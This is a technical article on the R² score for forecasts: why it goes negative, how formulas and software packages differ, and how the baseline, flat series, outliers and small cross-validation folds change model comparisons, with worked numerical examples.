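# The R² score for forecasts: what negative values mean, and how clipping and rescaling change model comparisons

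## What the R² score measures

The R² score, or coefficient of determination, measures how closely predictions match what happened by comparing their squared errors with those of a simple baseline, normally the average of the observed values. Statisticians first used it to describe how well a linear model fits the data used to build it. *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models* (Staerk, Klinkhammer and colleagues, 2024) traces this use to a 1921 article by S. Wright. Forecasters now also apply the score to data not used to fit the model, where it can be negative, which surprises people who learned that R² runs from 0 to 1.

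### From errors to a score

An observation is a recorded value, such as the number of visits to a website on Monday. A forecast is a model's prediction of that value. The forecast error is the observation minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. Squaring the errors removes the signs and gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1.

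The sum of squared errors (SSE) is the total of the squared errors over all n observations. The mean squared error (MSE) is SSE divided by n. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of MSE, so it has the same units as the data. Some regression software instead divides SSE by n minus the number of fitted parameters, and *Calculate and Compare Multiple Definitions of Coefficient of Determination* (Kobayashi, 2026) does the same for its MSE. For forecasts on new data, the usual divisor is n.

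An MSE is hard to judge by itself, because, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, point out, it depends on the measurement unit and on how much the data vary. An MSE of 25 would be superb for a site with thousands of daily visits and poor for tomorrow's temperature in degrees. The R² score therefore sets the error against a second sum, SST: the squared differences between the observations and their own mean. SST is simply the SSE of a flat forecast at that mean. This flat forecast is the baseline, though another simple forecast, such as the last value before the test period, can take its place. The score is then

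R² = 1 − SSE / SST

A score of 1 means that every forecast was exactly right. At 0, the forecasts have as much squared error as the mean of the observations, and below 0 they have more. In *Seasonal temperatures and hydrological conditions improve the prediction of West Nile virus*, an epidemiological modelling study, a score of −1 corresponds to twice the squared error of the mean, so −8 corresponds to nine times. The error ratio, SSE / SST, equals 1 minus R². The observations fix SST, but SSE can grow without limit, so R² has no lowest value.

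### Three forecasts of the same five values

Suppose the observations are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. Their mean is 14, and the squared differences from it are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, so SST is 40.

| | Forecast values | SSE | MSE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 11, 12, 13, 16, 17 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.925 |
| Forecast 2 | 15, 17, 19, 21, 23 | 125 | 25 | 5 | −2.125 |
| Forecast 3 | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 40 | 8 | 2.83 | 0 |

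Forecast 1 is off by 1 on three values. Forecast 2 predicts every rise exactly but is 5 too high throughout, so each of its five values adds 25 to the sum of squared errors. Forecast 3 predicts no rise at all but still scores much better than Forecast 2 because it is at the right level.

A score of 0 is better than it looks, because it matches the squared error of always predicting the mean of the five observations, which nobody knows until the last one has arrived. A forecaster who guessed 15 for all five observations at the outset would have an SSE of 45 and a score of −0.125.

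### Why a least-squares line stays between 0 and 1

The familiar range of R², from 0 to 1, applies when a least-squares line is scored on the data used to fit it. The line has the form a + bx, where x is some input, b is the slope and a, the intercept, is the height of the line at x = 0. The fitting procedure picks the a and b that make SSE as small as possible on that data. The candidates include the baseline, which has slope 0 and intercept equal to the mean of the observations, and whose SSE is SST. The fitted line's SSE therefore cannot exceed SST, so R² cannot fall below 0. R² cannot exceed 1 either, since a sum of squares is never negative. The same argument holds with many inputs, and Gundersen sets out the general case in *Coefficient of Determination*.

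The proof holds only if the flat line is among the candidates and the model is scored on the same data used to fit it.

The first condition fails when the line is fitted without an intercept, because every candidate line must then pass through the origin. The documentation of kvr2, a teaching package for the statistical language R that accompanies Kobayashi's manual, gives an example with ten points in which the input rises from 110 to 200 while the observations drift down from 180 to 145. The best line through the origin has to rise, from about 108 to about 197, and its R² is −8.2 on the data used to fit it.

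The second condition fails whenever a model is scored on new data. The line 8 + 2t passes exactly through 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 if t counts the observations from 1 to 5, so it scores 1 on those data. Over the next five steps it forecasts 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. Suppose the series instead dips and then climbs again, giving 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Each forecast is 4 too high, SSE is 80, SST is again 40, and the score is −1. A flat line at 20 would have done better. Least squares could have chosen that line, but it picked the line with the smallest SSE on the first five observations, where a flat line at 20 fits very badly. This is why Hawinkel and colleagues give the in-sample R² a range from 0 to 1 and the out-of-sample R² a range from minus infinity to 1.

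### What happens to "variance explained"

Textbooks often describe R² as the share of the variance that a model explains. That phrase rests on a piece of algebra. Write y for an observation, ŷ for its forecast, ȳ for the mean of the observations and e for the error. The distance of an observation from the mean is then (ŷ − ȳ) + e, and squaring and summing gives

SST = Σ(ŷ − ȳ)² + SSE + 2Σ(ŷ − ȳ)e

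The first term on the right is the "explained" part, the variation of the forecasts around the observed mean. If the last term is zero, SST is the sum of the explained part and SSE, so 1 − SSE / SST is the explained share. Gundersen shows that the last term is zero for least squares with an intercept, because the errors sum to zero and so do their products with the fitted values. Both properties follow from minimising SSE on the data being scored.

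These conditions may not hold on new data. For Forecast 1, the explained, residual and cross terms are 27, 3 and 10. The explained part is 27 out of 40, or 67.5%, while the R² score is 0.925. For Forecast 2, the terms are 165, 125 and −250, so the explained part is 412.5% of the total and the R² score is −2.125.

R² still compares a forecast with a baseline even when the variance can't be split into explained and unexplained parts. Hawinkel and colleagues define the out-of-sample R² as a comparison between a prediction model and a null model that always predicts the average. Forecast 1's squared error is 92.5% lower than the baseline's.

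### Several formulas under one name

Because the split does hold for a least-squares line with an intercept, people have written R² in many equivalent ways, but they have also used these formulas where they are not equivalent. In 1985, Tarald Kvålseth listed eight of them in *Cautionary Note about R²* and proposed a ninth based on medians. Kobayashi's manual contains all nine. The table gives their values for Forecasts 1 and 2 and for the line through the origin in the kvr2 example.

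| No. | Formula | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Line through origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² | 0.925 | −2.125 | −8.22 |
| 2 | Σ(ŷ − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² | 0.675 | 4.125 | 4.39 |
| 3 | Σ(ŷ − mean of ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² | 0.670 | 1 | 4.09 |
| 4 | 1 − Σ(e − mean of e)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² | 0.930 | 1 | −7.92 |
| 5 | squared multiple correlation of y with the model's inputs | n/a | n/a | 0.90 |
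| 6 | squared correlation of y and ŷ | 0.955 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy² | 0.997 | 0.877 | 0.93 |
| 8 | Σŷ² / Σy² | 0.960 | 1.809 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1 − (median of \|y − ŷ\| / median of \|y − ȳ\|)² | 0.75 | −5.25 | −9.02 |

For ordinary regression with an intercept, the first six definitions give the same value. The kvr2 documentation describes the definitions as converging in this case, but formulas 7 and 8 differ because they measure variation from zero instead of from the mean. They are meant for lines through the origin. In a six-point example from Kvålseth, the first six formulas give 0.981 for the ordinary least-squares line with an intercept, while formulas 7 and 8 give 0.997. Kvålseth recommended the first formula, which is the R² score as defined above. It cannot exceed 1, and it can be read as a reduction in error whatever method produced the forecasts.

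### Squared correlation and the R² score

The formula most often confused with the R² score is number 6, the squared correlation coefficient. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, which need not be the line where forecasts equal observations. Adding a constant to every forecast leaves r unchanged, and so does multiplying every forecast by a positive number. Forecast 2, which is always 5 too high, therefore gets a perfect squared correlation of 1, while Forecast 1 gets 0.955. Squared correlation ranks Forecast 2 higher even though Forecast 1 is much closer to the observations.

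Squaring the correlation also discards its sign. In the kvr2 example, the line through the origin rises while the observations fall, but the squared correlation between them is still 0.90.

A short identity shows exactly how the two measures differ. MSE equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors, and the variance of the errors depends on r and on the spreads of the two sets of numbers. Dividing through by the variance of the observations gives

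R² = r² − (r − s_f / s_y)² − (d / s_y)²

Here s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, and d is the mean forecast minus the mean observation. The R² score is the squared correlation minus a penalty for the wrong spread and a penalty for the wrong level, so it can never exceed the squared correlation. The score is 0.955 − 0.025 − 0.005 for Forecast 1 and 1 − 0 − 3.125 for Forecast 2.

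Staerk and colleagues measured the gap between squared correlation and the R² score on real data. They built models that predict traits such as height from genetic variants, age and sex, using UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, and then tested them on people of other ancestries. For height in the South Asian group, one model had a squared correlation of 0.566, slightly below its 0.591 in the European test group. Its R² score was −0.076. The model ordered people by height about as well as it did in the European group, but it systematically overestimated their heights.

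The choice of formula also changed which method ranked first. Among the three methods, snpboost had the highest squared correlation for that group (0.578) and BayesR had the lowest (0.553), but BayesR had the highest R² score (0.221). A similar reversal occurred even in a familiar population, the European test group, where the method with the highest R² score for body mass index had the lowest squared correlation.

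Staerk and colleagues suggest the squared correlation where a model only has to rank people by risk, and an error-based R² where someone will use the predicted values themselves. They also read a high squared correlation with a low R² score as a sign that rescaling and shifting the predictions might fix the model. That is reasonable, but the squared correlation is the R² score that forecasts would get after the best possible straight-line correction, and calculating that correction requires the test observations. For example, subtracting 5 makes Forecast 2 perfect, but nobody knew that before the period began.

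### Which software computes which

In Python, scikit-learn's *r2_score* computes 1 − SSE / SST. Its documentation warns that the result can be negative and that it "need not actually be the square of a quantity R". In one of its examples, the observations are 1, 2, 3 and the forecasts are 3, 2, 1. The score is −3, although the squared correlation between the two lists is 1.

The widely used R modelling package caret calculates R² as a squared correlation by default. caret's *Calculates performance across resamples* describes two options, "corr" for the squared correlation and "traditional" for 1 − SSE / SST, and an older help page on RDocumentation shows "corr" as the default for the function R2(). The code for caret's standard summary, in Kuhn and Mayer's *R/postResample.R*, always squares the correlation, so the "Rsquared" column can never be negative. For Forecast 2, the column would show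 1, beside an RMSE of 5. For Forecast 3, it would show a missing value because the correlation of a constant forecast is undefined, whereas scikit-learn returns 0.

In 2007 a user asked on the R mailing list why lm(), R's standard regression function, gave a model an R² of 67.52% while caret gave a very different value on the same data. Kuhn (2007) replied in *postResample R² and lm() R²* that several formulas exist and that caret used the squared correlation. The two values would have matched for a least-squares line with an intercept, so presumably one of those conditions did not hold. The model may have had no intercept, in which case lm() measures variation from zero, as in formula 7. With that formula, R's own summary gives 0.93 for the kvr2 line that scores −8.2 against the mean.

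The newer tidymodels packages for R have separate functions for the two measures, rsq() for the squared correlation and rsq_trad() for 1 − SSE / SST. In their shared example, predictions of chemical solubility score 0.879 on both. Randomly shuffling those predictions gives 0.002 by squared correlation and −1.01 by the traditional formula. The −1.01 is accurate, although Kuhn writes in the help page *rsq_trad* that the traditional formula can generate "inaccurate values" when a model is uninformative. Shuffling removes the predictions' link to the observations but leaves their average and spread unchanged. By the identity above, forecasts with no correlation and roughly the right spread should score about −1, and these do have about twice the squared error of always predicting the mean.

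If a package's documentation is unclear, scoring Forecast 2 from the five-point example is a quick way to check whether the package computes the R² score, which is −2.125, or the squared correlation, which is 1.

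## Why a forecast can score far below zero

A negative R² score means that a forecast had more squared error than the baseline, but it doesn't show why. In *Forecasting Megaelectron-Volt Electron Flux in the Earth's Outer Radiation Belt*, Kieokaew, Ginisty and colleagues (2026) predicted the intensity of high-energy electrons that can damage satellites. Using data at six-hour steps, their best model had an average R² of 0.91 six hours ahead and −0.48 three days ahead. At three days, its squared error was on average about 1.5 times that of predicting the mean. Those forecasts may have been at the wrong level, swung too widely or stopped following the rises and falls, and each fault needs a different repair. A score can also fall far below zero when the errors are small but the observations hardly vary, or when one forecast among a hundred good ones is very bad.

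### Splitting the score into three parts

The identity that links R² to the squared correlation also separates these three faults. In it, s_f and s_y are again the standard deviations (with divisor n) of the forecasts and the observations, and d is the mean forecast minus the mean observation.

The derivation starts from the two parts of MSE:

MSE = d² + variance of the errors

Each error is the difference between an observation and a forecast, and the variance of a difference depends on both spreads and on the correlation:

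variance of the errors = s_f² + s_y² − 2·r·s_f·s_y

The baseline always forecasts the mean of the observations, so its MSE is s_y². Dividing the forecast's MSE by s_y² therefore gives the error ratio. Write a for s_f / s_y, the spread of the forecasts relative to that of the observations, and b for d / s_y, the level error measured in standard deviations of the observations. Then

SSE / SST = 1 + a² − 2ra + b²

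R² = 2ra − a² − b²

Adding and subtracting r² turns the last line into the more readable form

R² = r² − (r − a)² − b²

The term (r − a)² is the penalty for forecasts that vary too much or too little, and b² is the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The derivation doesn't depend on how the forecasts were made, so the split is exact on new data.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this result in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1988. climpred, a Python package for checking climate forecasts, has a function named after Murphy that builds the score from the same parts. It labels the movement part conditional bias and the level part unconditional bias. The World Meteorological Organization also adopted the split in its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, which covers forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead. Forecasting centres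 have to supply the quantities behind all three parts for each point on a global grid. The manual links the correlation to phase errors (highs and lows at the wrong time), the ratio of the variances to amplitude errors, and the last part to overall bias.

In Forecast 2, the five-point example that is always 5 too high, the whole loss of 3.125 comes from the level.

### What each fault costs

The table applies the formula to forecasts with one or two faults each.

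| Forecast | r | a | b | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level wrong by 1 standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Level wrong by 3 standard deviations | 1 | 1 | 3 | −8 |
| Swings twice as wide as the observations | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swings three times as wide | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Correlation 0.5, same spread as the observations | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation 0.5, half the spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
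| No correlation, same spread | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Moves exactly opposite to the observations | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

An error in a forecast's level lowers the R² score in proportion to the square of the error. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed a case in which the observations run from 40 to 60, with a standard deviation of 6.06, and every forecast is 15 too high. The correlation is 1.00, but b, the level error divided by the standard deviation, is 2.48, and the R² score is −5.136. A flat forecast of 45 is only 5 too low on average and scores −0.682.

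The difference between scikit-learn's *explained_variance_score* and *r2_score* measures how much a nonzero average error lowers R². *explained_variance_score* subtracts the average error before scoring, as formula 4 in Kvålseth's list does. The two scores are equal when the errors average zero, and otherwise *explained_variance_score* is higher by exactly b², where b is the average error divided by the standard deviation of the observed values.

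Forecasts with the right average can still score below zero if they vary too much. Their score is a(2r − a), where r is their correlation with the observations and a is their standard deviation divided by that of the observations. The score is highest, at r², when a equals r, and it turns negative when a exceeds 2r. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore score best when they vary half as much as the observations. If they vary as much as the observations, the score drops from 0.25 to 0. Too little variation also lowers the score, but it can't make the score negative by itself as long as the correlation is positive.

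Good forecasts can look too smooth. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, point out that forecasts tuned to minimise squared error always vary less than the observations. Forecasts tuned to minimise the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) vary more, which lowers their R².

Mayer and Yang compared day-ahead solar power forecasts from 32,400 versions of a physical model. The version with the smallest squared errors cut RMSE by 36.13% relative to a simple reference forecast, and the version with the smallest absolute errors cut it by 33.65%. The best straight-line correction for each would raise those cuts to 36.42% and 36.07%. Such a correction can't change correlation, so most of the gap between the two versions came from level and spread.

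A forecaster who finds a wrong level or too much movement can estimate a correction on earlier data and apply it to later forecasts.

Forecasts that vary as much as the observations but are uncorrelated with them score about −1, as the shuffled solubility predictions did in the tidymodels example. Shifting and rescaling such forecasts can raise the score only to 0, by flattening them to the mean of the observations.

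The formula also limits how much of a very negative score can come from failing to follow the observations' rises and falls. If the forecasts have the right average level and vary no more than the observations, R² can't fall below −3, and it reaches −3 only when the forecasts are an exact mirror image of the observations around their mean. If the correlation is zero or positive, the limit is −1. A score of −8 or −74 must therefore involve a wrong average level or too much movement, relative to the spread of the observations. When that spread is tiny, even accurate forecasts can score this low.

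### When the observations barely vary

Suppose the observations are 13.9, 14.1, 13.9, 14.1 and 14.0, and the forecasts have the same errors as Forecast 1, which was off by 1 on three of the five values. SSE is still 3 and RMSE is still 0.775. But the observations now have a mean of 14 and an SST of only 0.04, so the R² score falls from 0.925 on the rising series to 1 − 3 / 0.04 = −74.

The score of −74 splits into 0.014 − 69.014 − 5. The 69.014 is large because the forecasts now range from 12.9 to 14.9 while the observations stay within 0.1 of 14, so the forecasts' standard deviation is more than eight times that of the observations. The 5 comes from a level error of only 0.2. The same level error lowered the score by 0.005 on the rising series, because SST was a thousand times larger there.

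The five errors are the same in every row of the next table, but the observations get flatter. In the second row the observations are 13, 15, 13, 15 and 14, and in the later rows they move closer to 14.

| Largest distance from the mean | SST | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the rising series) | 40 | 0.775 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.775 | −74 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.775 | −7,499 |
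| 0 | 0 | 0.775 | undefined |

How bad a score of −74 is depends on how the forecast is used. If the values are temperatures in a wine cellar, an error of less than a degree may be harmless. In a laboratory that has to keep its temperature within 0.1 degrees, the forecast would be useless, and always predicting 14 would be much better. R² is −74 in both cases because it doesn't account for how large an error has to be to matter.

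R² scores of different time series can differ even when the models fit about equally well, because R² depends on how far the observations spread around their mean. *Complex-Phase, Data-Driven Identification of Grid-Forming Inverter Dynamics* (Büttner, Würfel and colleagues, 2024), which models the voltage of devices that connect renewable energy to the grid, warns about these differences but attributes them to the mean, which changes from series to series. The mean itself has no effect, since adding 100 to every observation and every forecast leaves R² the same.

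Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, found negative R² scores with both small and large errors. They predicted a Canadian icebreaker's fuel use from sensor readings taken every second. When they trained and tested the models within short stretches of the record, the average R² was negative for almost every model and reached −12.23 for ridge regression, a form of linear regression. Yet RMSE was often lower than under the other two testing schemes. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an R² of 0.01 on the short stretches, but its RMSE was 59 litres an hour, against 72 and 86 under the other schemes.

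The proposed explanation for the low scores is that a ship's operating conditions change little within a short stretch, so fuel use also varies little and even modest errors are large by comparison. A physical formula with three fitted constants, too simple to overfit, also averaged −2.78, which is good evidence that the testing scheme lowered the scores. A negative score still means that the average fuel use over that stretch would have been a closer forecast.

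In another comparison, the score fell because the errors grew. Random forest, another method based on decision trees, scored 0.99 when the test data were a random fifth of the records and −0.36 when they were the latest fifth. Its RMSE rose about elevenfold, from 17 to 188 litres an hour. RMSE equals s_y times the square root of 1 − R², so the published figures imply that the spread of the observations, s_y, was about 173 litres an hour in the random test data and 161 in the latest fifth. The denominator of R² therefore changed little. Chittamuru and colleagues attribute the score of 0.99 to the random split, which put near-copies of almost every test record into the training data.

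### Constant observations and scikit-learn's replacement rule

When every observation is the same, SST is zero and R² has no finite value. Baygin and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the forecasts have any error, the formula divides a positive number by zero and the score is minus infinity. If the forecasts are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

By default, scikit-learn replaces minus infinity with 0 and the undefined result with 1. The force_finite option, added in version 1.1, controls this behaviour. In the documentation's example, all three observations are −2. Three exact forecasts score 1, and moving one of them by 0.00000001 lowers the score to 0. A forecast that was wrong by a million would also score 0. With force_finite set to False, the function returns minus infinity or NaN ("not a number") instead.

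According to the documentation, infinite values would disrupt procedures such as a grid search, which tries many model settings and keeps the one with the best average score. A single constant stretch of data would give every imperfect setting an average of minus infinity, so the search could not rank them. With the replacement, scores on the other stretches determine how those settings rank. This is a sensible default for choosing settings, but it can mislead people who compare or report scores.

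In the table above, the score falls from −74 to −7,499 as the series gets flatter, but scikit-learn returns 0 when it is completely flat. This jump is a problem because rounding alone can cause it. If someone stores the observations 13.9, 14.1, 13.9, 14.1 and 14.0 as whole numbers, they all become 14. The same forecasts then have a slightly worse RMSE, 0.780 instead of 0.775, but their score rises from −74 to 0.

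A score of 0 normally means that the forecast did as well as the mean. On a constant series, the mean is exactly right and gets a 1, so a 0 means that the forecast did worse than the mean by an unknown amount. Two models with very different errors both get 0, so the series doesn't help to choose between them. Anyone averaging R² over many series should count the constant ones and look at their RMSE separately. Clipping low scores before averaging makes the jump smaller, but it doesn't distinguish a flat series from a bad forecast.

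Other software may handle the same data differently. In *R2 score return -inf*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user reports getting minus infinity from data that had caused no trouble in scikit-learn. According to the reply, the likely reason is constant observations. RAPIDS's *cuml.metrics.r2_score* has the same force_finite default as scikit-learn. A series with a single observation also has an SST of zero, but scikit-learn returns NaN for it.

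### One very bad forecast

One very large error can push R² far below zero even when all the other forecasts are good. For example, if half of 100 observations are 1 and half are −1, their mean is 0 and SST is 100. If each forecast is wrong by about 0.32, SSE is about 10 and R² is about 0.9. Adding one more point, with an observation of 0 and a forecast of 30, raises SSE to about 910 and leaves SST at 100, so R² falls to about −8.1.

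In the split, nearly all of this loss appears as too much movement, with (r − a)² at 8.1. Shrinking every forecast towards the mean would raise the score, but it would make 100 good forecasts worse to compensate for one bad one. The split uses averages over the whole period, so it can't distinguish forecasts that always swing too widely from a single bad miss. The individual squared errors show the difference, because the one bad forecast accounts for 900 of the total 910, or 99%.

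A single error is enough to make R² negative when its square exceeds SST. Since SST is n times the variance, the error must exceed √n standard deviations of the observations. With 100 points, that is 10 standard deviations, which is rare unless something has broken, such as a sensor or a unit conversion. With a seven-day test period, it is only about 2.6.

Whether an error is large therefore depends on the spread of the observations. Baygin and colleagues compare two models on 100 points. Model A is off by 2 on every point. Model B is off by 0.5 on 95 points and by 30 on the other five, which account for more than 99% of its SSE. Model B still has an R² of 0.849, because the observations have a standard deviation of about 17, so an error of 30 is less than two standard deviations. Model A has a higher R², at 0.987, but model B has a slightly lower mean absolute error (1.975 against 2.000)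 and a much lower median absolute error (0.5 against 2).

However, median-based measures can hide serious failures. Kvålseth's formula with medians gives 0.9 for the 100-point example both before and after the forecast of 30, even though that error would matter to someone who had spent money based on the forecast.

### One very large observation

An extreme observation can also raise the score. If the model forecasts 0 for each of the same 100 observations, SSE and SST are both 100, and R² is 0. Adding an observation of 30 that the model forecast as 25 increases SSE by (30 − 25)² = 25, to 125. It also moves the mean to about 0.3 and increases SST to 991, so R² becomes 1 − 125 / 991 = 0.87.

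The model gets a high score of 0.87 even though it still has no skill on the 100 ordinary points. The large observation accounts for 89% of SST, so the score mostly measures how well the model forecast that one event. The squared correlation is also high, at 0.90. A user issuing flood warnings may want such a score, because forecasting 25 when the river reaches 30 is useful and small movements on dry days matter little. The score would be badly misleading for planning daily deliveries, which depends on the ordinary days.

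Missing an extreme observation lowers R² much less than wrongly forecasting one, even when the errors are the same size. If the good forecasts with an R² of 0.9 also include a forecast of 0 for an observation of 30, the error is 30, just as it was for the forecast of 30 that never came true, and SSE is again 910. But the observation raises SST to 991, so R² is 0.08 instead of −8.1. A model that never forecasts spikes therefore risks a much smaller drop in R² than one that sometimes forecasts them wrongly.

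The order of the inputs matters for the same reason. scikit-learn expects the observations first and the forecasts second, and its documentation notes that the function is not symmetric. Swapping the two lists would turn the −8.1 into 0.09.

### A checklist

When a score is negative, or suspiciously high, four checks usually find the reason.

1. **The mean error.** Subtract the mean observation from the mean forecast. If the difference is larger than the observations' standard deviation, the level alone puts R² below zero.
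2. **The spread of the forecasts.** Divide their standard deviation by that of the observations. A ratio above 2 guarantees a negative score, and a ratio above 2r does so for forecasts with correlation r.
3. **SST.** Divide it by n and take the square root, which gives the observations' standard deviation in the units of the data. If this is smaller than any error that would matter in practice, rely on RMSE. If it is zero, find out what the software returns.
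4. **The largest contributions to SSE and SST.** Sort the squared errors and the squared distances from the mean. If one point supplies most of either sum, calculate R² again without it and report both values.

The table shows these checks for four examples. "Mean error" is the mean forecast minus the mean observation.

| Example | R² | Mean error | Forecasts' standard deviation | Observations' standard deviation | SST | Largest share of SSE | Largest share of SST |
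|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 2, always 5 too high | −2.125 | 5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| Flat series | −74 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 33% | 25% |
| One forecast of 30, observation 0 | −8.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| One observation of 30, forecast 25 | 0.87 | −0.05 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 991 | 20% | 89% |

In the second and third examples, the forecasts vary far more than the observations. A single point accounts for 33% of the SSE in the flat series and 99% in the series with one bad forecast.

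## Choosing the baseline

An R² score compares a model's forecast with a baseline forecast, so its sign depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Forecast 2, which is always 5 too high, scores −2.125 against the mean of the five observations and 0.877 against a forecast of zero for all five. Both scores are correct, and they differ because the observations lie between 10 and 18, so zero is a much worse forecast than the mean.

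### One set of forecasts, five baselines

No constant forecast has less squared error than the mean of the test period. To see why, take any constant c and split each difference y − c into (y − ȳ) + (ȳ − c). Squaring and adding over the n observations gives

Σ(y − c)² = SST + n(c − ȳ)²

The cross term drops out because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The last term is positive for any constant other than ȳ, so that constant's sum of squared errors is larger than ȳ's by n times the squared distance between them.

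Because ȳ is unknown until the test period ends, people often use the training mean, zero, or the last value before the test period as the baseline instead. The table shows the R² scores of Forecasts 1 and 2 against each baseline, assuming the training period averaged 10 and ended on 8.

| Baseline | Baseline's squared error | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-period mean, 14 | 40 | 0.925 | −2.125 |
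| Training-period mean, 10 | 120 | 0.975 | −0.04 |
| Last value before the test period, 8 | 220 | 0.986 | 0.43 |
| Zero | 1,020 | 0.997 | 0.88 |
| Previous observation, updated at each step | 20 | 0.85 | −5.25 |

The baseline in the bottom row uses the observed 8 to forecast the next value, 10, then uses 10 to forecast 12, and so on. Because it uses observations that arrive during the test period, it is a fair comparison only for a model that also forecasts one step ahead from the latest data. A model that had to issue all five forecasts at the start should be compared with a constant forecast of 8.

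Forecast 1 beats Forecast 2 in every row. All models scored on the same series share a denominator, so the baseline can't change their order. It can change the gap between the two forecasts' scores, which is 3.05 with the test-period mean and 0.12 with zero. When scores are averaged over many series, the baseline can also affect which model wins, because it changes how much each series counts.

A published score against the test-period mean is easy to convert to another constant. Let g be the distance between c and ȳ, measured in standard deviations of the observations. Then

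1 − R² against c = (1 − R² against ȳ) / (1 + g²)

With the training mean of 10 as the baseline, g² is 2, so Forecast 2's error ratio falls from 3.125 to 1.04. A constant forecast of c has an R² of −g² when the baseline is the test-period mean.

Changing the baseline can shift the score a lot on real data. *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*, a blog post, forecasts the last twelve months of AirPassengers, a standard series of monthly airline passenger numbers with a strong upward trend. With the test-period mean as the baseline, the training mean scores −8.24 as a forecast, and a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, scores 0.54. With the training mean as the baseline, the seasonal forecast would score 0.95.

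The post argues for the test-period mean, even though it uses future data, because a score of 0 then sets a high standard. To reach it, a model must do as well as a constant forecast that gets the period's total exactly right. This is a good argument for long test periods, but in short ones the standard can be impossible to meet.

### Eleven people who mostly answered 9

In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, Simmons (2026) traced a set of very negative published R² scores to small test samples. The scores come from a psychology paper, *Putting Psychology to the Test*, which reanalysed data from Many Labs, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. In the experiment behind these scores, participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Some imagined they had paid for the ticket and others that it had been free, and all rated from 1 to 9 how likely they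 would be to go. The scores cover the 15 of 36 laboratories that found a statistically significant effect. The model predicts only two values, one rating for the treatment group and another for the control group.

The psychology paper used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, called folds, fits the model on nine of them and forecasts the tenth, then repeats this until it has forecast every fold once. The paper averaged the ten R² scores for each laboratory. The median laboratory had an R² of 0.051 on the data used to fit the model and −0.128 in cross-validation. The paper attributed this to overfitting, but Simmons found that hard to believe because a model with one yes-or-no input can hardly overfit.

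The lowest score, −0.881, came from 113 participants at Koç University in Istanbul. The fold 1 model, 6.66 + 1.15 × treatment, where treatment is 1 or 0, scored 0.019. The fold 9 model, 6.39 + 1.19 × treatment, gives nearly the same predictions but scored −8.077.

The difference came from the people being predicted. None of the 11 test participants in fold 9 gave a rating below 7, and most answered 9. Their mean was 8.73, while the 102 people in the training data used the whole scale and averaged 6.91. The baseline was the test participants' own mean, which no model trained on the other 102 people could reasonably have predicted.

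These figures are enough to rescore fold 9 against the training mean, 6.91. The fold's eleven whole-number ratings have a mean of 8.73, so they add up to 96, three less than eleven 9s. They must therefore have been either nine 9s, an 8 and a 7, or eight 9s and three 8s. In the first case, always predicting 6.91 gives a total squared error of 40.5 and the model's is 38.0, so the model scores 0.06. In the second, it scores 0.49. Either way, the model that scored −8.077 beat the training mean, which was available beforehand.

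Simmons then repeated the analysis with three folds, so each test sample from Koç had 37 or 38 people. The Koç score rose from −0.881 to 0.027, and most of the 15 laboratories now had positive scores. This happened even though each model was built on two-thirds of the data instead of nine-tenths, which should make it slightly worse.

Chance alone gives the mean of a small test sample a considerable advantage as a baseline. Predicting 0.5 for each of ten fair coin flips is the best possible forecast, but it scores −0.19 if seven come up heads. For n independent, normally distributed observations, a forecaster who knows the true average still scores −1 / (n − 3) on average, which is −0.125 with 11 observations and −0.03 with 38. Scores on individual folds are skewed around these averages, because a fold whose answers happen to cluster can score −8 while no fold can score above 1.

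In the 15 samples, the models' errors were almost the same on new people as on the people used to fit them. The largest difference in mean absolute error was 0.06 points on the nine-point scale. Overfitting would have made the errors clearly larger on new people. RMSE was slightly lower on new data in 13 samples, although a least-squares fit should do a little worse on new cases. This may be an artefact of averaging RMSE over small folds, since the average of several square roots is lower than the square root of the average. Mean absolute error doesn't have this problem, and it was slightly higher on new data, as expected.

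As Simmons acknowledges, the psychology paper is still right that R² on the fitting data is usually too optimistic. But these negative scores are poor evidence for that, because they come mostly from test samples of around a dozen people and partly from averaging the folds' scores instead of pooling their errors.

### When the mean is too easy to beat

The mean can also be a very weak baseline. If a forecast of the series 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 is always off by 1, SSE is 100 and SST is 83,325, so R² is 0.999. Repeating the previous value, which requires no model, is also always off by 1, so the forecast scores 0 against that baseline.

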